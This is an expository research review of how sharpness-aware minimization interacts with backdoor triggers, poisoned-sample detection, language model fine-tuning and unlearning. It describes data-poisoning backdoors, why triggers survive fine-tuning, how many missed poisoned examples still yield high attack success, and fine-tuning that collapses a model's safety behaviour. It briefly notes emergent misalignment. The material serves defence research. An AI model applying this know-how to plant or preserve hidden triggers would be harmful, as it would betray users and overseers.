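Training with SAM on data that contain trigger examples can make a network respond more strongly to the trigger. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, found this in image classifiers. In contrast, the response to the trigger weakened when Zhu and colleagues used SAM to fine-tune backdoored networks on clean images.

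When a network is trained on clean images, keeping its response to the trigger does not lower the loss. But if the training data include stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit", a network that ignores the sticker gets those examples wrong, which raises the loss. To remove the response, a sharpness penalty would have to outweigh that increase.

### Why triggers differ from random wrong labels

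Most trigger examples have wrong labels, but SAM's resistance to random wrong labels may not extend to them. If a tabby is randomly mislabelled "dog", the training data still contains correctly labelled cats that show the model the right label. But if every sign with a particular sticker is labelled "speed limit", no example pairs the sticker with a different label.

Trigger examples also push the weight on their shared feature in the same direction. Suppose 100 examples each push a weight by one unit. The net push is 100 units if they all push the same way, but typically about 10 if the directions are random, because most of the pushes then cancel.

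*BackdoorBench* (2024) measured how closely the gradients of different examples agree, using CIFAR-10 and the Blended trigger. For each weight, the researchers divided the square of the average gradient by the variance of the gradient across examples. This ratio was larger for trigger examples than for clean ones at every trigger strength and every share of trigger examples tested, especially early in training. The researchers attribute this to the trigger examples' common target class. Trigger examples also had longer gradients, but at a share of 0.1% there were too few of them to dominate training.

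Networks tend to learn triggers early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks, and in all of them the average loss fell much faster on trigger examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. Stopping training early helps against random wrong labels, but it doesn't help if the network has already learned the trigger.

Some triggers take longer to learn. In the *BackdoorBench* experiments, the loss on BadNets examples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, perhaps because random changes to the training images disrupted the small patch. The network still learned the trigger eventually. For LC, the attack that leaves the labels correct, one defence picked out 500 examples based on their loss early in training. All of them were clean when trigger examples made up 5% of the data, but all of them were trigger examples when the share was 10%.

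Early learning matters because per-example SAM gives extra weight to examples that a linear model already fits. Suppose the score in favour of the training label is 3 for trigger examples, 1 for ordinary examples and −1 for randomly mislabelled ones. If SAM's uphill move lowers each score by 1, it multiplies the influence of trigger examples by about 2.5, ordinary examples by 1.9 and mislabelled ones by 1.2. The same reweighting that helps against random wrong labels would then favour the trigger most.

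This is an inference from the linear model, and the effect may be small in practice. Each trigger example in this calculation still has less influence than an ordinary one (0.12 against 0.50), and the network has already learned the trigger. Baek and colleagues also found that reweighting explained little of SAM's benefit in deep networks.

### Why a penalty may notice the trigger but not remove it

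A shared trigger is also much more visible in the average loss than a single memorised example. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 examples in the earlier calculation carry the same trigger:

| Direction in weight space | Examples that use it | Curvature for each | Curvature of the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private to one memorised example | 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Shared by the trigger examples | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
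| Shared by all examples | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The average curvature along the trigger direction is 100 times that along the private direction. Trigger examples would also appear in more of SAM's batches. With random batches of 100, about 63% contain at least one trigger example, while only 1% contain a particular memorised example.

However, the network can flatten the trigger direction without forgetting the trigger. Suppose it gives the target class a probability of 90% on trigger examples. If forgetting the trigger lowered this to 1%, the loss on each trigger example would rise from about 0.1 to 4.6, and the average loss over all the data would rise by about 0.045. With a radius of 0.05, flattening the trigger direction completely would reduce the worst-case rise in loss by at most ½ × 0.5 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0006. Forgetting the trigger would therefore increase the average loss by about 70 times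 as much as it reduced the worst-case rise.

Greater confidence would lower both the loss and the curvature. If the probability rose from 90% to 99.9% while the slope of the network's score stayed the same, the average curvature along the trigger direction would fall from 0.5 to about 0.006. A sharpness penalty could then reward the network for learning the trigger more thoroughly.

These steps are also inference. SAM may limit the network's confidence by keeping its outputs small, as in Baek and colleagues' experiments, but the attack success rate depends only on which class gets the highest score. A network that gives "speed limit" a probability of only 60% on every sign with a sticker still has an attack success rate of 100%.

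### Are triggers sharp or flat?

Measurements of ordinarily trained networks show that the loss on trigger images is sharp for some attacks and flat for others. *BackdoorBench* trained networks on CIFAR-10 with triggers in 10% of the images, then measured curvature separately on trigger and clean images. For LF, SIG and Trojan, which use the same pattern on every image, the loss was even flatter on trigger images than on clean ones. For Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet, whose changes depend on the image, the loss on trigger images could be very sharp. It was also very sharp for BadNets, even though that attack uses the same patch every time.

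In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, backdoored networks became clearly sharper than clean ones late in training, when they had learned both the ordinary task and the trigger. The paper's theorem gives backdoored networks a higher upper bound on curvature, but this doesn't prove that their curvature is higher.

By contrast, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) argues that a trigger should barely change the curvature with respect to the weights. In linear regression, the Hessian depends on the inputs but not on their labels, and adding a faint pattern to a few inputs changes it very little. When Granziol and Flynn planted a trigger in handwritten digits and trained a logistic regression model, the largest curvature with respect to the weights rose only marginally, while the curvature with respect to the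 pixels rose much more. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to deep networks.

Backdoored networks were flatter under another kind of measurement. *CLIBE* (2024) altered the weights of text classifiers to make them favour a target class, then measured curvature at the altered weights. Curvature was significantly lower in ten backdoored models than in ten clean ones. This result applies to a region near the trained weights, not to the minimum that training reached.

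The results may differ because the studies use different triggers and calculate the loss on different data. The model's confidence may also explain why some triggers are flat. A trainer can't assume that a trigger is sharp enough for a sharpness penalty to single it out.

### SAM and ordinary training on the same data

The closest direct test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks on contaminated CIFAR-10 data with ordinary training and with SAM at a radius of 0.1. They used ten attacks, with triggers in 5% of the images in the main experiments. They measured each unit's response to a trigger by how much its activation changed when they added the trigger to a clean image.

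SAM made the units that were already most sensitive to the trigger respond to it more strongly, and sometimes made the other units respond less. The weights of the most sensitive units also grew, whereas FT-SAM shrinks them when training on clean data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the trigger examples in the training set.

A proof for a two-layer ReLU network supports the result. If a unit is active and has a large enough output weight in favour of the target class, a SAM update on a trigger example increases the unit's response more than an SGD update does. This may be because SAM's uphill move lowers the network's probability for the target class, which makes the gradient that raises it again larger. But the same reasoning applies to an ordinary example with that label, so the proof doesn't explain why SAM would strengthen the response to triggers in particular.

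A stronger response doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful. If the network already gives the target class for every trigger image, the attack success rate can't rise. We know of no published experiment that compares attack success for SAM and SGD on the same contaminated data across different trigger shares and radii. Zhang and colleagues varied both, but to test how well they could detect trigger examples. They report an average attack success rate of 31.8% when triggers made up 0.1% of the data, but don't say which training method this refers to.

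Granziol and Flynn's results with SGD suggest where a direct comparison would be most informative. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different trigger shares and learning rates:

| Trigger share | Attack success, learning rate 0.01 | Attack success, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 77.2% |
| 0.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 98.6% |

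When at least 1% of the images contain the trigger, SGD already learns it so well that SAM could hardly increase how often the trigger works. At 0.1%, the result depends heavily on the training settings. The lower learning rate made the trigger less effective, but it also made learning worse overall, reducing ordinary test accuracy from about 89% to 85%.

Their linear model produces a similar rise and plateau. Without regularisation, and with fewer input numbers than examples, its average output on new trigger inputs is proportional to

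α²θ/(1 + α²θ),

where θ is the trigger share and α is the strength of the trigger. For α = 10, this expression is 0.09 at a share of 0.1%, 0.5 at 1% and 0.91 at 10%. Each additional trigger example therefore matters most when there are few of them.

Weight decay further complicates the comparison. Granziol and Flynn found that weaker weight decay helped reduce attack success at low trigger shares and normal learning rates, whereas a stronger penalty on the weights reduced it in Zhu and colleagues' clean fine-tuning. A fair test of SAM would therefore use the same learning rate and weight decay for both methods.

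### Training on data you can't vouch for

A trainer who doesn't know whether the data contain triggers shouldn't count on SAM for protection. Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards may not remove the triggers either. *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2025) found that, in image models, triggers in flatter regions of the loss landscape survive later fine-tuning better. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same in language models in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*.

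SAM may be more useful for finding trigger examples before the final training run. Zhang and colleagues train a first network with SAM, extract and rescale its features for every training image, then use existing detectors to look for suspicious images. The table compares two detectors used this way with the same detectors used on an ordinarily trained network without rescaling, when 5% of the CIFAR-10 images carried a trigger.

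| Trigger and detector | Triggers found, ordinary → SAM | Clean images wrongly flagged, ordinary → SAM |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Spectral Signature | 70.8% → 92.3% | 2.4% → 1.2% |
| BadNets, Beatrix | 56.6% → 98.8% | 5.0% → 0.5% |
| Blended, Spectral Signature | 32.9% → 94.6% | 4.4% → 1.1% |
| Blended, Beatrix | 5.0% → 99.8% | 5.0% → 1.5% |

SAM accounts for most of the improvement in finding triggers. With the Blended trigger, SAM without rescaling raised the share of triggers that Spectral Signature found to 90.6%, while rescaling without SAM raised it to 60.4%. SAM did not help every detector equally. With the Activation Clustering detector, the share of clean images wrongly flagged in the BadNets test rose from 0.1% to 13.3%.

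Even a good detector can miss enough trigger images to plant a backdoor. If 2,500 of 50,000 images carry the Blended trigger, Spectral Signature with SAM finds 2,365 and misses 135. After the trainer deletes the flagged images, those 135 make up about 0.3% of the remaining data. In Granziol and Flynn's experiment, with a different trigger and network, that share was enough for an attack success rate of at least 70%.

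Detection also requires some images the trainer can trust. Zhang and colleagues used 250 clean images per class, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. When images with triggers made up only 0.1% of the training data, detection found less than 60% of them on average, even with SAM.

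## Do these results hold for fine-tuned language models?

Most of the experiments used image classifiers. When researchers trained language models from scratch, SAM gave slightly worse results than ordinary training, and its gains in fine-tuning have mostly been small. SAM can also make it harder to restore knowledge that was deliberately removed from a model. But we know of no published experiment that tests whether a sharpness penalty removes a planted trigger from a language model.

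### Why SAM does worse on text

In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text. They compared SAM with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. For the four models with 2 million to 118 million weights, SAM gave a slightly higher loss on new text than AdamW, even though each SAM step needs twice the computation.

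To find the cause, they split SAM's effect into two parts. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss is

∇L(w) = J(w)·e(w),

where J is the slope of the logits with respect to the weights and e is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. SAM's penalty on steepness can therefore fall in two ways. On the *logit path*, the model changes its probabilities, and so e. On the *functional path*, it changes J, which means that its logits respond differently to a shift in the weights.

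The two paths correspond to two parts of the Hessian, H = H_G + H_F. For each example, H_G contains the factor

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities. H_F contains the second derivatives of the logits. If u is the gradient rescaled to length 1, the slope of the penalty is ρH_G u + ρH_F u, and the lengths of the two terms show which path dominates.

In vision transformers, the logit and functional terms were of similar size for most of training. In language models, the logit term made up nearly all of the slope. The terms also tended to point in partly opposite directions. For example, if the logit term is (10, 0) and the functional term is (−1, 1), their sum is (9, 1). A step against this sum increases functional sharpness because the logit term outweighs the functional term.

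A model can lower its measured sharpness through the logit path by becoming overconfident, because the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ shrinks to zero as the model puts all its probability on one token, whether or not that token is correct. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Changing the model's predictions from 50% each to 90% and 10% lowers p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.09, but raises the average loss from 0.69 to 1.20. Singh and colleagues call this kind of reduction in sharpness spurious. Their main experiments show that the logit path dominates, but don't directly show that the SAM models were overconfident.

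The measured curvature does show that flatness and performance came apart. These are the results for a model with 23.9 million weights:

| Training method | Loss on new text | Top eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had by far the lowest top eigenvalue and the worst loss. Of the radii Singh and colleagues tried for SAM, the smallest, 0.1, was usually best, and the loss quickly worsened as the radius grew. They suggest that the best radius is zero, which means not using SAM.

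### Functional SAM

Functional SAM, their alternative, keeps SAM's uphill move but uses it only to recalculate J:

w ← w − η J(w + ε̂)·e(w).

Baek and colleagues tested nearly the same hybrid on image classifiers with wrong labels, and changing only the Jacobian term gave almost all of SAM's benefit. The main difference is that they used a separate perturbation for each example. The useful part of SAM may therefore be the same in both settings, although Singh and colleagues didn't study wrong labels or memorisation. They trained their models on each piece of text only once, which leaves less opportunity to memorise it.

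The preconditioned versions also rescale the uphill move with the statistics AdamW uses to rescale its steps. In a model with 2 million weights, Functional SAM lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.88, and preconditioning lowered it to 3.86. The table gives the losses for larger models, each trained on an amount of text proportional to its size.

| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional SAM |
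|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Failed | Failed | 2.61 |

The failed runs became numerically unstable. In shorter runs of the largest model, gradually increasing the radius prevented this. SAM then matched AdamW's loss of 3.08, and preconditioned Functional SAM reached 3.05.

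The differences in the table are small but probably not due to chance, since repeated runs differed only at around the fourth decimal place. The gain from preconditioned Functional SAM shrank from 0.06 for the smallest of these models to 0.02 for the two largest. When every model trained for 10,000 steps instead, the gain stayed between 0.03 and 0.04.

Functional SAM still needs two gradients per step, and both methods ran for the same number of steps, so AdamW used only about half the computation. For the model with 117.9 million weights, AdamW's loss was 3.28 after 10,000 steps and 3.12 in the table's run, which was at least 1.8 times as long. That improvement is several times the gain from Functional SAM. If there is enough new text, training longer with AdamW may be a better use of the extra computation.

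All of these models were trained from scratch. Singh and colleagues write that SAM has a poor record on language, with fine-tuning as the main exception, and cite 2022 work by Bahri and colleagues. They also point out that fine-tuning moves the weights a shorter distance than training from scratch does.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many people fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. LoRA trains far fewer weights, but it brings back the rescaling problem, because a change to either B or A alters their product more when the other matrix is larger.

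Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, try to avoid it by measuring the perturbation in the full matrix. Their method, FMLoRA, estimates the gradient of the full matrix from the gradients of B and A, calculates SAM's uphill move E, and transfers it to B alone:

change in B = (1/s)·E·A⁺,

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The transfer is only approximate. Any change to B still passes through A, so it can't produce most of the possible changes to the full matrix. A faster version, EFMLoRA, replaces the current uphill move with a running average of earlier ones and needs only one gradient per step.

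The first tests of FMLoRA and EFMLoRA used RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights. With only a few training examples per task, the average score over six tasks was 80.0 for LoRA, 81.3 for LoRA with ordinary SAM, 82.3 for EFMLoRA and 83.1 for FMLoRA. The first two scores come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the gain. On eight tasks with full training sets, LoRA averaged 88.4 and EFMLoRA 89.4. Two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, account for over two thirds of that gain.

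The benefit was smaller when models had to write text. One task was to turn restaurant data into sentences, scored with BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human-written text. GPT-2 Large scored 69.9 with LoRA, 70.0 with FMLoRA and 70.2 with EFMLoRA. Fine-tuning took 8.5 hours with LoRA, 17.5 with FMLoRA and 10.0 with EFMLoRA.

The best radius also depended on the task. Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, scored 90.1% on a set of science questions when fine-tuned with LoRA. EFMLoRA raised this to 91.6% with ρ = 0.2, but with the other three radii it scored slightly below LoRA. On questions from blind users about their own photographs, the best radius was 0.05, which raised the score from 50.7% to 51.7%. Picking the best radius from the reported scores makes these gains look more dependable than they are.

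Deng and colleagues conclude that sharpness is closely related to generalisation in LoRA. But their main experiments compare scores and running times without measuring sharpness, so they show that the method can help but don't show that flatness is the reason.

### How far can the weights move?

Large language models can withstand substantial random changes to their weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested their general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. The researchers call the region of almost constant scores a basin. It was hard to see in a model with 0.5 billion weights and became clearer as models grew.

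Researchers testing Qwen2.5-7B concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score intact when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Across 7 billion weights, this noise moves the model a distance of about 0.01 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 840, thousands of times SAM's usual radius. A move of the same length in a carefully chosen direction destroyed every ability they tested.

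The training loss can vary within a basin of constant scores, because Chen, Wei and colleagues count each answer as right or wrong, and a model can become less certain without changing its answer. When they used probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and had no sharp edge. Their worst-case moves were also far longer than SAM's, so we can't use them to judge how sharp these models are within SAM's radius.

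Fine-tuning directions fell between random directions and the worst directions. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an officially fine-tuned version behaved much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that differs from the original training data, gave a narrower basin. After ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers, the model's safety behaviour collapsed quickly along the fine-tuning direction, while its knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed intact. So a direction can be very sharp for one behaviour and flat for others, and a measure that averages over many behaviours could miss that sharpness.

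Chen, Wei and colleagues also report that training a model to withstand random noise in its weights reduces forgetting during later fine-tuning. This helps preserve abilities that people want to keep, but a wider basin should protect unwanted behaviours in the same way. That fits the finding that triggers in flatter regions survive fine-tuning better.

### Making removed knowledge harder to relearn

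*Unlearning* is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model while leaving the rest. It often fails the test that exposed the backdoor defences, because fine-tuning on a few examples of the removed material can bring it back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, try to prevent this by adding SAM to the unlearning objective:

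min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of F(w + ε) + λR(w) ].

F is the forget loss, which is high when the model still has the unwanted knowledge, and R is the retain loss, which is high when the model has lost something useful. The uphill move shifts the weights to recover the unwanted knowledge, as an attacker would. Training then lowers F at the shifted weights to suppress that knowledge, while lowering R at the original weights to preserve the model's other abilities.

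On two benchmarks, SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently made removed material harder to relearn. One, WMDP, tests whether a model still has knowledge that could help someone carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The other, MUSE, tests whether it has forgotten particular books or news articles. The smoothing methods also gave some protection against jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get around a model's safeguards.

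Each step needs three gradients, two for F and one for R, while unlearning without SAM needs two. If every gradient takes the same time to compute, each step takes 50% longer.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that describe images. These models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they mention objects that aren't there. An existing method, EFUF, trains the model to make captions with such objects less likely, and also trains it on accurate captions to preserve its other abilities. The paper's method, SARE, uses the same kinds of data but calculates the gradient for the hallucinated captions after an uphill move.

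They then fine-tuned the treated models on 60, 100 or 140 of the examples that had encouraged hallucination. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object. Before treatment, it was 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl.

| Model and method | After unlearning | 60 examples | 100 examples | 140 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 48.9 |
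| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 34.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3 | 42.3 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

In LLaVA, 140 examples undid 93% of EFUF's improvement but only about 1% of SARE's. In mPLUG-Owl, they undid 60% of EFUF's and 26% of SARE's. SARE's final hallucination rates are lower partly because its improvement was more stable and partly because it reduced hallucination more to begin with. More ordinary fine-tuning, on about 10,000 examples from the original training data, raised SARE's rates to 37.9% for LLaVA and 47.2% for mPLUG-Owl, compared with 48.2% and 58.6% for EFUF.

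Fang and colleagues attribute this stability to a flatter loss, but they didn't measure sharpness because they thought it would take too much computation in models of this size. They used resistance to further training as a substitute. That makes the explanation circular, since flatness was supposed to explain that resistance.

The radius again had a narrow useful range. In a separate comparison on LLaVA, the hallucination rate was 44.0% with a radius (ρ) of 0.01, 29.1% with 0.05, 29.5% with 0.10 and 50.2% with 0.15. The treatment removed none of the hallucination at 0.15. At 0.10, the model was much worse at answering whether an object was present, scoring 70.6 compared with 85.9 at 0.05.

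SARE's steps took only 7% longer than EFUF's, because SARE updates a small part of the model and reuses the processed images for the second gradient. The slowdown would be larger when training a whole model.

### Stabilising a removal is different from causing it

Both unlearning methods include a separate term that specifies what to remove, and SAM keeps it removed when the weights shift. Fine-tuning on clean data has no term that specifies what to remove.

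For example, suppose an unwanted behaviour appears whenever a weight is above 1, and the weight starts at 1.5. Ordinary unlearning might lower it to 0.95, and a later increase of 0.1 would bring the behaviour back. With a radius of 0.2, SAM would have to suppress the behaviour even with the weight raised by 0.2, so it would lower the weight to 0.8 or less. With only clean data, SAM would leave the weight at 1.5 if the weight had no effect on the loss on that data.

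We can't tell from unlearning results whether a sharpness penalty removes a behaviour that nobody has identified. FT-SAM did suppress unknown triggers in image classifiers, probably because the triggers shared weights with ordinary features. But the networks quickly relearned them.

Adding SAM to a backdoor removal method doesn't always make the removal last, either. When Min and colleagues used SAM with reconstructed triggers to remove backdoors from image classifiers, a few real trigger examples restored almost the entire backdoor. SAM protects against small changes to the weights, within a set radius, but an attacker who fine-tunes for long enough can move the weights beyond it.

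### Triggers and emergent misalignment

A direct test of whether a sharpness penalty removes triggers would plant one in a language model, fine-tune the model on clean text with and without the penalty, and compare the attack success rates. We know of no published study of trigger removal in generative models that includes this comparison. The curvature edit that reduced verbatim recall in language models doesn't substitute for this comparison, because it isn't a sharpness penalty.

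FT-SAM's results may not carry over to language models. It seems to work partly by enlarging gradients that had almost vanished because the image classifiers already fitted their clean images with near certainty. Language models remain uncertain about most ordinary text. Even at a loss of 2.61, the lowest in Singh and colleagues' experiments, the geometric mean probability of the correct token is only about 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore already move the weights substantially, leaving less for SAM to add. This argument is weaker for small fine-tuning sets that the model can learn almost perfectly.

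LoRA adds another difficulty because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrices it adds could only counteract a trigger stored in those weights, and removing the matrices would restore the backdoor completely.

Evidence on other unwanted behaviour is just as indirect. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. A 2026 study of this effect found that varying the learning schedule did not lead to better-aligned solutions at a similar loss. The study did not test a sharpness penalty, which might still help because it changes the objective as well as the path training takes. But it could help only if the well-behaved solutions were flatter than the misaligned ones, and we have no evidence that they are.
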